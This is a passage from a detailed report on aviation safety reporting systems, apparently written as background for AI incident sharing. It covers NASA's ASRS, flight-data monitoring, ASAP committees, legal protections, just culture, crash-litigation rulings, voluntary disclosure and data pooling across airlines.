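The circular waives the penalty "although a finding of violation may be made". Suppose a controller sees on radar that a pilot has strayed into closed airspace, and the pilot reports the mistake to NASA six days later. The FAA can't use that report, but it can open a case based on the radar data and find that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot then keeps the license by showing the stamped identification strip.

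The finding still counts, so if the same pilot makes another inadvertent mistake three years later, the third condition rules out a waiver even if the pilot reports it promptly. The FAA still can't use the second report as evidence, but it can penalize the pilot if it proves the violation by other means. Only findings trigger the five-year limit, so pilots can file any number of reports without using up their protection.

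If the FAA also waived the finding, someone could break the same rule repeatedly and appear each time as a first offender. Under the present terms, the FAA forgives an honest mistake once but can still spot a pattern. However, even the most careful reporters have no protection in the worst cases, because reports of accidents lose both the waiver and confidentiality.

The FAA narrowed the waiver in July 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed it, and wrote the ban on using reports into regulation the same year. Reynard thought that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program. He thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, which the waiver gives, but that use immunity, which the ban gives, was essential. The waiver is also less secure than the ban because it rests on a circular that the FAA can reissue.

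Confidentiality has held up well. The FAA stated in 2021 that it had never been breached under NASA's management. This is the agencies' own account, but a pilot whose ASRS report turned up in an enforcement case would have had good reason to protest.

### Fifty years of reports

NASA's reporting system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter of operation (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). By 1997 the annual total was about 32,000 (Corrie, 1997, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The later figures in the table come from Connell and from NASA's briefing.

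| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 45,603 |
| 2010 | 58,683 |
| 2013 | 80,840 |
| 2016 | 91,970 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

Reports averaged about 11,000 a month in the first half of 2025, according to the ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alert messages.

Many of the changes that follow alerts are small. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the required standards, but that it would enlarge a painted X marking unusable pavement and move it closer to the runway edge so crews would not mistake the area for a taxiway. Another notice that year concerned a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while waiting, because the pilots' and controllers' charts gave different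 directions for it. The FAA arranged a correction.

NASA also credits ASRS with "considerable" input into the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars crews from nonessential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight. The rule had other supporters, so the reports' contribution is hard to judge, and NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The responses to alerts are easier to count. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA sent 130 alert bulletins and received 108 responses, and action was under way on 70 of these. From 2007 to 2016, according to Connell, NASA issued 2,100 alerts and received 887 responses. In 21% of the responses, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 12% it had started to. That makes roughly one change, finished or under way, for every seven alerts. A further 15% of respondents had begun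 to act before the alert arrived, while 21% disputed the facts and 13% said they had too little information to act.

These last two complaints follow predictably from confidentiality. An airport manager who doubts an alert can't ask the pilot what happened, and NASA's analysts can't investigate for them. The FAA and NASA evaluated the program in the 1990s and concluded that the alert process needed improvement. Corrie writes that improving it was difficult mainly because of the limits imposed by immunity and confidentiality.

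The agencies did not give up either protection to get better alerts. The 2021 conditions for the waiver match those Reynard quotes from the mid-1990s almost word for word, except for an added allowance for people who learn of a violation late. Analysts still remove identities before sending an alert. NASA and the FAA discuss selected alerts in a monthly teleconference, but the responses from 2007 to 2016 suggest that the underlying weakness remained. Keeping both protections seems right given what happened in 1975, because more informative alerts would not help if pilots did not file reports.

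### What the reports cannot show

ASRS reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but they can't show how often it occurs. Suppose crews make *N* flights, an event happens on a fraction *p* of them, and someone reports a fraction *q* of the events. The expected number of reports is then

reports = *N* × *p* × *q*.

If there were one event per 10,000 flights and crews reported one event in ten, NASA would receive 10 reports from a million flights. If a union campaign persuaded crews to report twice as often, NASA would receive 20, though flying would be no more dangerous. Twice as many flights would also double the number of reports.

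The number of flights, *N*, measures *exposure*, the amount of activity in which the event could have happened. ASRS doesn't collect it. An analyst can sometimes find a suitable figure elsewhere, but dividing the number of reports by it gives only *p* × *q*, and no one knows *q*. For example, reports fell 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is very weak evidence of whether an average flight became safer.

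*q* also isn't the same for everyone. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers, who have their own reporting program. We can't conclude from these counts that pilots make almost 18 times as many mistakes. The waiver probably skews the sample too, because a pilot who knows that a controller saw the mistake has more to gain from filing than one who thinks nobody noticed.

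Reporters also get things wrong. The FAA says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. It advises against using ASRS data to determine trends, but considers the data very effective for identifying hazards. For example, one credible report that two charts disagree is enough to justify checking them.

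NASA used a separate project, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, to try to measure how often events occur. It surveyed people in aviation instead of waiting for them to write in. NASA expected the surveys to become permanent and track event rates over time, but the project never met these goals and NASA curtailed it in January 2007, according to *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office.

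## Flight-data monitoring and reporting inside the airline

An airline can use recordings from its own aircraft to measure how often events happen, which NASA's reports can't show. This is called flight-data monitoring, or FOQA in the United States, where it is voluntary. An airline can also collect reports from its own employees through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and these help explain what the recordings show.

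### From the aircraft to the analyst

Airliners carry a crash-resistant flight data recorder for accident investigators. For monitoring, airlines often add a *quick access recorder*, which stores similar readings on a memory card or other easily removed medium. Some of these recorders handle more than 2,000 *parameters*, such as airspeed, height and flap position, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). They record most parameters once per second. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute drops about 17 feet between readings, which is close enough for judging an approach. The jolt of a hard landing can last less than a second, so airlines may want to sample some parameters more often.

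Mechanics collect the data every 3 to 20 days, unless the aircraft transmits it wirelessly. The airline's software then converts the raw data into units such as knots and feet, and searches for *exceedances*, moments when a recorded value passes a set limit. Airlines take their limits from the aircraft's manuals and their own procedures, and often set several for the same parameter to grade severity. For example, an airline might count every bank of more than 45 degrees to track the trend, but investigate each one that reaches 60 degrees.

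Next, an analyst checks that the exceedance is genuine. *CAP 739* (2013), a manual from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, warns of sensors that stick and show 1.3 g on a parked aircraft, when the correct reading is 1.0 g. An accurate reading can also have a harmless explanation. For example, an aircraft that moves far from one runway's guidance beam may be crossing over to land on a parallel runway.

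Exceedances don't include flights that stayed just inside the limits, so airlines also keep some measurements from every flight, such as the highest airspeed on final approach. They can then notice the whole fleet getting faster before many aircraft pass the limit. They can also compare airports. If all types of aircraft descend steeply into one airport, the cause may be its approach procedure or air traffic control. If only one type does, the aircraft or its crews' training is the more likely cause. A monitoring team, which includes pilots' representatives, reviews the trends about once a month and recommends changes.

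### The gatekeeper

An airline knows who flew each flight, so it can identify the crew from a recording just as it can from a signed report. The crew also cannot choose whether the recorder runs. Pilots' unions therefore negotiate the terms of monitoring for their members.

Under the usual terms, the software hides anything that would identify a crew, and only a *gatekeeper*, normally an airline captain chosen by the union, can recover it. The monitoring team needs the gatekeeper's consent to ask a crew about an exceedance, and the gatekeeper usually calls the crew.

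The gatekeeper has little time to contact a crew, because under the FAA's model plan the airline permanently removes the identifying details seven business days after the data reaches its monitoring office. If mechanics collect the data only every 20 days, a crew may get a call about an approach it flew almost a month earlier and may not remember much about it.

The model plan also commits the airline never to use monitoring data to discipline a pilot. The British manual allows exceptions for gross negligence and for a continuing, unacceptable risk, under a procedure that the airline and its crews have agreed in advance. According to the UK CAA, airlines very rarely need this procedure. A pilot may get extra training instead of being disciplined. The airline should schedule the training discreetly, which is harder for a captain than for a copilot.

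### Counting unstable approaches

An approach is *unstable* if the aircraft is too fast, descending too quickly, off its path or not yet set up for landing by the time it should have settled. An aircraft that arrives too fast may run off the end of the runway. The UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Based Precursors Project* (2012) tested ways of detecting unstable approaches on 837 flights by one British airline's Airbus A320s.

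For aircraft other than Airbus models, the project recommended an airspeed between 5 knots below and 20 knots above the reference landing speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The descent rate should be between 200 and 1,000 feet per minute. The aircraft must stay within the limits for 15 seconds to count as stable. The project recommended recording an event when an approach is unstable below 1,000 feet, with 500 feet as a second threshold.

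The software also checked the flaps and landing gear, but the project's list of recommended limits gives no height by which a crew must set them. In the British manual's example, an airline whose procedures call for landing configuration by 1,000 feet could set three grades of exceedance, at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet.

Here is an invented approach by an aircraft with a reference speed of 135 knots, which makes the permitted range 130 to 155 knots.

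| Time (seconds) | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Descent rate (feet per minute) | Flaps and gear set for landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 166 | 1,300 | No |
| 10 | 990 | 161 | 1,200 | No |
| 20 | 800 | 157 | 1,100 | Yes |
| 30 | 630 | 152 | 950 | Yes |
| 40 | 480 | 147 | 800 | Yes |
| 50 | 350 | 143 | 750 | Yes |

At 990 feet, the flaps and gear are not yet set for landing, and the speed and descent rate are outside limits. The crew has the flaps and gear set by 800 feet, so the late configuration gets only the mildest grade. Speed and descent rate come within limits between 800 and 630 feet and stay there. The software records an unstable approach below 1,000 feet, but not below 500.

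Suppose an airline with 1,000 flights a day analyzes a month's recordings, covering 30,000 approaches, and finds 900 that were unstable below 1,000 feet. Its rate is

900 ÷ 30,000 × 1,000 = 30 per 1,000 approaches.

The 30,000 approaches are the exposure, which NASA's reports lack. The airline should count only approaches with usable data. Otherwise, losing a batch of memory cards would make its flying look safer.

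With this many events, the airline can learn quickly whether a change has worked, whereas with only fatal accidents to go by, it would have to wait decades. If unstable approaches occur independently, chance would typically move a monthly count of 900 by about 30, the square root of 900. A fall to 800 in the month after a training campaign would probably be too large to be chance, although better weather might explain it instead of the training.

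The rate also depends on where the airline sets its limits. Suppose 300 of the 900 approaches broke only the descent-rate limit, and none of those 300 exceeded 1,400 feet per minute. If the airline raised that limit to 1,400, it would count 600 unstable approaches, and its rate would fall from 30 to 20 per 1,000 without any change in how its pilots flew. The approach in the table would still count, because it was also too fast.

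The British airline used a limit of 1,400 before the trial. The UK CAA lowered it to 1,000 and lengthened the period for confirming stability from 10 to 15 seconds. These changes affected the height at which the aircraft first counted as stable on fewer than 10% of approaches. Adding bank angle and engine power to the test would have had a larger effect than tightening the existing limits, changing that height on 194 of 573 approaches (34%).

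The FAA warns that a trend loses value when it mixes old and new definitions. If the airline has kept its old recordings, it can use them to recalculate the trend under the new definition, which it could not do with written reports.

Even with a fixed definition, a higher rate does not necessarily mean worse pilots. At one airport in the trial, aircraft approached the runway straight in from one direction but had to make a late turn from the other, and the heights at which they settled differed considerably between the two. An airline that often lands from the direction that requires a late turn could have a high rate even with excellent crews.

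### Reports to a joint committee

Under ASAP, pilots, mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers can report safety problems if their employer has signed an agreement covering their group. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current terms. Reports go to an *event review committee* with one representative each from management, the employees' union or group, and the FAA. Unlike NASA's analysts, the committee can investigate an event and interview the people involved.

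The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what should follow. Each member must find a decision acceptable, though not necessarily the best one. Their superiors are not supposed to overrule them. If the members can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, or a medical or qualification issue, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept it.

Since 2018 the law has presumed that a report qualifies, but the committee can still exclude it. It must exclude reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five". It also excludes reports of reckless conduct, events outside the person's job and intentional violations, except in some emergencies. It may reject a report if the person has repeated a mistake, from the same cause, after the committee dealt with it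 before.

The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report is accepted. The committee may ask the employee to complete training or counseling, which should not appear in their personnel file. If the employee doesn't complete the corrective action for an apparent violation, the committee excludes the report and the FAA can investigate. When the problem lies in the airline's procedures, the committee can only recommend a change. The airline may decline, but the program's manager must record why.

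Whether ASAP should accept reports of accidents is disputed. In January 2006, a mechanic died in El Paso, Texas, while tracing an oil leak on an engine that two airline pilots were running. The pilots reported the accident through ASAP, and the committee accepted the report. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, objected that ASAP exists to uncover events that would otherwise stay hidden, whereas federal investigators examine accidents anyway. It also found that the FAA's member of the committee had once been a pilot for the same airline.

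The FAA replied that crews might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with investigators, and that a committee could recommend corrections sooner. The auditors rejected this argument, but the 2020 terms still don't list accidents among their exclusions. NASA's stricter system gives accident reports no protection.

### Why an airline needs both

The recording of the invented approach shows that the aircraft was fast and descending steeply, but not why. A controller may have kept it high for too long, or the crew may have been distracted. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* examined 195 safety reports from one airline and found that performance varied mainly in four tasks: controlling speed, configuring the aircraft, managing the flight path and communicating with air traffic control. The first three show up clearly in flight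 data, but a confusing conversation with a controller does not. The reports, however, can't show how many approaches went wrong.

The UK CAA describes an airline that found a problem in its flight recordings but had to watch crews in a simulator to understand it. While reviewing go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, analysts noticed that one crew had taken more than 30 seconds to raise the landing gear after moving the flaps. The airline added go-arounds to its next simulator sessions, which showed how easily crews forgot the gear if the pilot who was not flying failed to call out "positive climb".

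The two sources can also correct each other. Flight data can replace a pilot's rough impression of an event with measurements. If a pilot describes an event that the software missed, the trigger or the data may be faulty. When the software finds a serious event that nobody has reported, the gatekeeper, who represents the crew, can encourage them to file a report. This provides a firsthand account of the exceedance and brings the crew under the reporting program's protection.

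### Adoption and results

Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), has supported flight-data monitoring since the 1970s. By 2004, British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had each used it for more than 20 years. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made monitoring a standard for airliners over 27 tonnes from January 2005. Britain requires it by law, and the CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* specifies that the requirement covers every aircraft in scope, not just a selection.

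The United States ran demonstration projects in the 1990s and kept the program voluntary. The FAA's guidance suggests starting with 15 to 25 aircraft, so an American airline's early rates might not represent its whole fleet.

The FAA published its first ASAP circular in January 1997, but a May 2000 study described a test program for one airline's pilots, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. By January 2009, 73 airlines were taking part under 172 agreements, 66 of them with pilots. According to the FAA, the airlines that shared voluntary safety data through the national pool, ASIAS, accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations in April 2016.

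Evidence of what these programs achieve comes more from testimony than from measurement. The FAA reports that airlines with monitoring programs agree that the findings have prevented accidents, but concedes that it is almost impossible to put a value on accidents that did not happen. Exceedance rates are easier to measure, but comparing them before and after a change can mislead. Airlines tend to act after a period with many exceedances, and a rate that was high partly by chance would probably have fallen anyway. A fairer test would keep the definition of an exceedance fixed and compare the rate with that of similar runways or fleets where the airline changed nothing.

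The DOT Office of Inspector General found discouraging signs in ASAP. One airline identified missed checklist items as its most serious problem in the first quarter of 2006 and planned to stress them in pilot training, but they were still a problem in the next two quarterly reports. In another quarter, one airline received 310 reports but made only three safety improvements. The auditors went too far in arguing that repeated reports of the same problem showed that a program was ineffective. Training that draws attention to checklists may also lead pilots to report more of their lapses, although the figures don't show that the program worked either.

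### When pilots withdrew

ASAP depends on employees trusting that their reports won't be used against them, and in the 2000s pilots at several airlines lost that trust. Delta's pilots withdrew from the program in December 2006. Their union objected to the airline giving pilots who had filed reports extra check rides, in which an examiner assesses a pilot's flying. According to Delta's managers, the union thought the airline should not even interview those pilots.

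At American Airlines, management wanted to remain free to discipline pilots for reported events that the company had also learned of in some other way, and the two sides could not agree on wording to limit that power. Pilots at US Airways and Comair also ended their programs over what happened to people who reported.

The auditors blamed a widespread belief that ASAP was an amnesty. In the FAA's own reviews, 50% of respondents described this perception in fiscal year 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007, although the 2006 review had only 12 participants. The Air Line Pilots Association argued instead that many pilots regarded any corrective action, including simulator training, as punishment. That is understandable, since a pilot can fail a check ride, but a committee that could never require training could do little when a report revealed a gap in a pilot's skills.

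Delta's pilots rejoined in January 2009 at the FAA's urging, after about two years without the program. By May, US Airways had restored its agreement and American was restoring its own.

In 2009 the FAA still sent a warning notice or letter of correction to the author of an accepted report if it had other evidence of the event. It ended this practice, which had been a grievance, in October 2015. The FAA's 2020 terms match management's position in the dispute between American and its pilots. An airline may not use an accepted report to discipline its author, but it may act on information obtained independently. Any party can still leave the program at any time for any reason.

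## Legal protection for volunteered information

A pilot who reports a mistake takes four risks. The FAA could suspend the pilot's license, the airline could discipline the pilot, a journalist could obtain the report through a public records request, and lawyers for crash victims could demand it for a lawsuit. An airline that hands over its own records faces all of these risks except employer discipline.

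A *safe harbor* is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use volunteered information against the person or company that gave it. US law provides fairly solid protection against the FAA and public records requests but very little in court, and it leaves most employer discipline to private agreements. In the table, CFR stands for the Code of Federal Regulations and USC for the United States Code.

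| Risk | Source of protection | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by the FAA | 14 CFR 13.401 for flight data; FAA policy for ASAP reports and company disclosures | Crimes, deliberate acts, evidence from other sources |
| Discipline by the employer | Agreements between airlines and unions; 49 USC 42121 against retaliation | What the airline learns independently |
| Public records requests | 14 CFR Part 193; 49 USC 44735 | De-identified information; under Part 193, also criminal cases and uncorrected dangers |
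| Use in lawsuits | No rule written for these reports | A judge can order the airline to hand them over |

### The regulator, the employer and the public

The protection for flight data dates from the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which added section 13.401 to the regulations. Airlines and pilots' associations had warned that they would stop taking part without such a rule. The FAA first proposed not to use the data to punish anyone, but to allow its use in "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, and the agency dropped that exception. It will not use an airline's monitoring data in any enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

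In return, the airline must follow a plan that the FAA has approved, send the agency combined statistics and report each correction it makes. If the airline fails to fix a hazard found in its own data, the FAA can withdraw approval, and data collected after that is not protected.

Like the ban on using ASRS reports, the rule protects the data but not the conduct they reveal. If the combined statistics show one airline's aircraft descending too steeply into a particular airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and penalize the airline for violations they see. The FAA expected to use the statistics this way, to send its few inspectors where they were most needed.

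Federal rules offer less protection against employers. When the FAA was writing Part 193, some commenters asked it to protect people who report from retaliation. The agency replied in *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) that this went beyond the law it was carrying out. It pointed to 49 USC 42121, which protects airline and contractor employees who report safety violations to the federal government. That law more obviously helps a mechanic who exposes a supervisor than a pilot who admits a mistake. Pilots rely mainly on their ASAP agreement and the union's gatekeeper.

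The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release documents on request unless an exception applies, so airlines let FAA staff inspect flight data on the premises but would not let them take it away. Congress created an exception in 1996, reasoning that the public would lose nothing because it did not already have the information.

Part 193 implements that law. The FAA can designate a type of information as protected if it finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering it. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) does this for flight data. The agency then refuses public records requests for the information, but the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* sets out several exceptions. The FAA may publish a de-identified summary to explain a new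 rule, use the information in a criminal investigation, or disclose it to correct a danger that nobody has fixed. The underlying statute, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, now also binds third parties that receive the data from the FAA.

In 2012 Congress added section 44735 to Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The section bars the FAA from releasing ASAP reports, monitoring data and analyses based on them, including those from the national pool, and the agency does not have to designate the information as protected first. In 2024 Congress extended the ban to information that companies submit in connection with safety management systems, even where a regulation requires the system. This extension is harder to defend, because secrecy is meant to get the government information it could not otherwise obtain.

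Some commenters in 2001 wanted the FAA to require the information instead of asking for it. The FAA declined, for much the same reason that NASA keeps its own system voluntary.

### Just culture

*Just culture* is the aviation term for the principle used to decide which mistakes deserve protection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture in which people are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

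The regulation covers both mandatory and voluntary reports, and it binds employers directly, which the American rules mostly don't. An employer may not penalize staff for what a report discloses, whether they wrote it or are only mentioned in it. National authorities must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law takes precedence. These protections do not cover willful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

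An honest mistake is easy to judge. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude, notices the error and reports it has made a mistake that a trained colleague might also make, and both the European and American rules protect the report.

A shortcut that everyone takes is a much harder case. Suppose mechanics on a night shift routinely sign for a second check that nobody has time to carry out. They are doing what the job has taught them to do, but they know the rule and break it on purpose. The breach is therefore not inadvertent, and a European authority could start proceedings. It is open to argument whether the breach is also willful misconduct, which would remove the other protections too. The FAA's policy for company disclosures is stricter, treating any deliberate act as intentional if the person knows that a regulation forbids it, however common the practice. The mechanic who reports such a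 shortcut therefore has less protection than the pilot who slipped, even though the airline badly needs to hear about it.

A captain who ignores repeated warnings and lands in a violent storm to avoid a delay has acted recklessly, and neither system protects reckless conduct. The European test would deny protection even if no one was hurt, because the landing seriously compromised safety.

Whether a report of a concealed defect is protected depends on who makes it. A manager who knows that a part is cracking and hides it has committed willful misconduct, even if the manager reports it later. An engineer who discovers the concealment and reports it is using the system as intended. In the United States, the manufacturer may also have a legal duty to report the defect, and a company can't claim credit for volunteering what it already had to disclose.

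The practice of just culture has lagged behind the rules. Each EU country must name a body to enforce these protections, but 11 had not done so, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020). In small companies, colleagues could often work out who had written a report even without a name on it.

Reports to the European database nevertheless rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. Most countries don't separate voluntary from mandatory reports, so the increase doesn't show that people had become more willing to volunteer information. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but the European Commission conceded that it could not isolate the regulation's contribution.

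### Safety reports in crash lawsuits

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a stage called *discovery*. Documents protected by a *privilege*, such as a client's letters to a lawyer, are exempt. Families suing an airline have good reason to want its safety reports, because earlier reports of the same hazard would show that the airline knew about it. *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023), which presents the view of plaintiffs' lawyers, argues that important facts often first come out in discovery, even though the NTSB investigates crashes publicly.

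American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. More than 130 lawsuits followed, and the airline refused to hand over 23 documents from its version of ASAP, which had begun the year before the crash. Judge Marcus (1997), in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, had to decide whether any privilege covered the documents.

American first relied on a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which some courts grant to a company's internal reviews. Marcus rejected this argument because the airline had prepared the reports for outsiders, namely the FAA and the pilots' union. He then created a new privilege for ASAP material, using a test from a then-recent Supreme Court decision about psychotherapists' notes. The test weighs the private and public benefits of confidentiality against the value of the evidence withheld from the court.

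Marcus thought the court would lose little by protecting the reports, because without confidentiality pilots would probably stop writing them and the families would have no documents to demand. His evidence for this came largely from sworn statements by the airline and other aviation organizations, which had a stake in the outcome. He also rejected a compromise under which the airline would hand over the reports under seal and without pilots' names, because pilots might still be less candid if opponents in a lawsuit could use what they wrote.

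The families objected that an airline could put every warning into ASAP and so prevent anyone from proving that it had known of a danger. Marcus called this concern legitimate and made the privilege qualified. The families could overcome it by showing that they had a specific need for the documents and could not get the information elsewhere. He acknowledged that this would be difficult for people who had not seen the documents, and ordered American to give him all 23 so that he could review them privately if the families made their case.

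Eleven years later another court reached the opposite result. Comair Flight 5191 had crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. Comair did not want to give its ASAP reports to the families' lawyers and warned that the program would "wither and die" if it had to. Judge Forester (2008), in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006*, upheld a magistrate's order to disclose them.

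*Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege*, a law firm's summary by Nemsick (2008), gives the reasons for the ruling. Comair admitted that Congress had created no privilege specifically for ASAP. The 1996 law concerned release to the general public, which does not include lawyers bound by a confidentiality order. The FAA's regulations expressly allow court-ordered disclosure. The Cali decision predated those regulations, so Forester did not follow it. Federal courts had already refused to read a privilege into the regulations in a 2005 Colorado case and in litigation over a crash at Belle Harbor, New York. Forester concluded that if disclosure to litigants endangered safety, Comair should raise the matter with the FAA or Congress.

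Claims Journal (2008) reported that the judge had allowed the reports into evidence, but the order concerned discovery. A document produced in discovery may never be shown to a jury. Comair handed over the reports in March, according to AIN (2008), and the Regional Airline Association called the ruling a threat to the program's integrity.

Congress has since addressed only part of this problem. Section 44735, passed four years after the ruling, stops the FAA from releasing reports to the public but creates no privilege that would let an airline withhold them from a plaintiff.

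ASAP survived the ruling, and 73 airlines were taking part 11 months later. The pilots who left the program in the 2000s withdrew over discipline, which seems to worry them more than lawsuits, where the airline usually pays. None of this shows whether pilots' reports became more guarded. Given this evidence, Forester's compromise, which allowed disclosure under a confidentiality order, seems reasonable because it lets families obtain proof that an airline ignored a warning and did not end the program.

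### Voluntary disclosure by companies

Airlines can also report their own violations under a separate program, whose current terms are in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). The FAA takes no action against a company if it accepts the report and the company completes the promised repairs to its procedures. It accepts a report only if:

1. The company told the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the agency learned of it in another way.
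2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. It does not call the company's qualifications into question.
4. The company immediately stopped the conduct that caused it.
5. The company has a plan, acceptable to the FAA, to prevent a recurrence and to audit the result itself.

If the FAA rejects a company's report, it can generally use all of it as evidence against the company. Suppose a violation carries a penalty *P*, inspectors would find it on their own with probability *f*, and the FAA rejects a report with probability *r*. The company's expected penalty is *f* × *P* if it doesn't report and *r* × *P* if it does. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, reporting is cheaper only when *r* is smaller than *f*.

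If a violation carries a $1 million penalty, inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it, and a disclosure has a 2% chance of being rejected, then staying silent costs a company $100,000 on average and disclosing costs $20,000. If inspectors would find only one violation in 100, the average cost of silence falls to $10,000, which is less than the cost of disclosing. Some companies would report anyway, but a program that forgives penalties still depends on inspectors who might otherwise impose them.

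The FAA restated its protections from enforcement in 2023 to attract more repair firms and smaller commercial operators to its voluntary reporting programs, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023).

### Southwest's missed inspections

Critics of Part 193 had predicted that it would let the industry hide safety problems. Their best evidence came later, from the company disclosure program. Southwest Airlines was among those that filed briefs supporting confidentiality in the Lexington case. On March 6, 2008, sixteen days after the ruling in that case, the FAA proposed to fine Southwest $10.2 million.

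A year earlier, Southwest had told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA counted 59,791 flights that these aircraft made in violation of its order between June 2006 and March 2007. Southwest then flew them another 1,451 times before it finished the inspections, and it found cracks in six of them.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2008 that the FAA supervisor who oversaw Southwest's maintenance had known the aircraft were still flying and did not ground them. He had also encouraged the airline to use the disclosure program, through which it could avoid a penalty. The inspector general described the local FAA office's relationship with the airline as overly collaborative, and found that the office had repeatedly accepted disclosures of similar violations without making sure that Southwest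 fixed the cause. The case became public largely because two FAA inspectors persisted with their complaints and testified to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in April 2008.

Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The FAA revised the disclosure program that April, and in 2012 Congress required the agency to check whether an inspector or the company itself had already found a violation with the same root cause. The same law set up an office to investigate whistleblowers' complaints and restricted former inspectors from representing airlines they had recently overseen. A senior manager must now agree before an inspector accepts or closes a disclosure, although the manager can delegate this. The FAA still decides case by case whether to accept the disclosure of a repeat violation.

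Defenders of voluntary programs can point out that Southwest broke the terms of this one by not stopping the violation at once. The FAA had also answered critics in 2001 by arguing that protection brings in information it would not otherwise receive. Southwest's disclosure was an example, since FAA inspectors might have taken much longer to discover the missed inspections themselves. The inspector general found that they had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with such orders since 1999.

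This reply persuasively defends accepting disclosures, but it assumes that the FAA will act on them. The FAA official who received Southwest's disclosure contributed to the problem, and confidentiality made his decision harder for others to see.

### What each side gives up

Authorities generally give up the right to use volunteered information as evidence, and in some programs they also waive the penalty. The public loses the right to read the records. In exchange, the authorities learn of hazards they would probably have missed, and they can require a correction as a condition of leniency. Developers who share AI incidents have no comparable safe harbor.

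Legal protection must not cover crimes, recklessness or deliberate violations, or companies could knowingly break a rule and then avoid punishment by confessing. It must also exclude anything the law already requires a company to report, or companies could gain protection by presenting mandatory reports as voluntary. Authorities must remain free to act on what they discover themselves and to intervene when a disclosed danger continues. After the Southwest case, it is hard to justify letting one official who works closely with a company decide whether to accept its disclosure.

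## Pooling data across airlines

Flight-data monitoring lets an airline measure events that happen hundreds of times a month, such as unstable approaches. It works poorly for a hazard that occurs once in a million flights. Most airlines won't encounter such a hazard in a given year, and an airline that encounters it once may take it for a fluke. If airlines combine their records, an analyst can see that the hazard keeps occurring.

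### Why a rare hazard needs many flights

Suppose a hazard causes an event with probability *p* on each flight, independently of other flights. Over *n* flights, the expected number of events is λ = *n* × *p*, and the chance of seeing at least two is very nearly

1 − *e*^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

Two events are the fewest that could suggest a pattern. For a hazard that occurs once in a million flights, the results are:

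| | Flights a year | Expected events | Chance of none | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One airline | 300,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 4% |
| A pool of airlines | 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 99.95% |

On its own, the airline would have to wait more than five years for an even chance of seeing two events.

About 33 airlines of this size would together make 10 million flights. In a typical year, about 25 of them would have no event, seven would have one, and one would have two or more. The airline with two would have reason to investigate, but would probably look for a fault in its own training or maintenance, since its records would not show that seven competitors had the same problem.

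The calculation assumes that every event reaches the pool. If crews report only one event in ten, the pool will receive an average of one report a year, and the chance of receiving two or more in a year falls to 26%. This is a good reason to pool flight recordings as well as written reports. It also assumes that airlines label events in the same way. If one airline files an event as an altitude error and another files the same kind of event as a navigation error, analysts might not count the two together.

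### How ASIAS works

The main American pool is ASIAS, which the FAA started in 2007 with 11 airlines. Before sending in ASAP reports and flight recordings, an airline removes details that would identify the crew or the company (DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, 2013).

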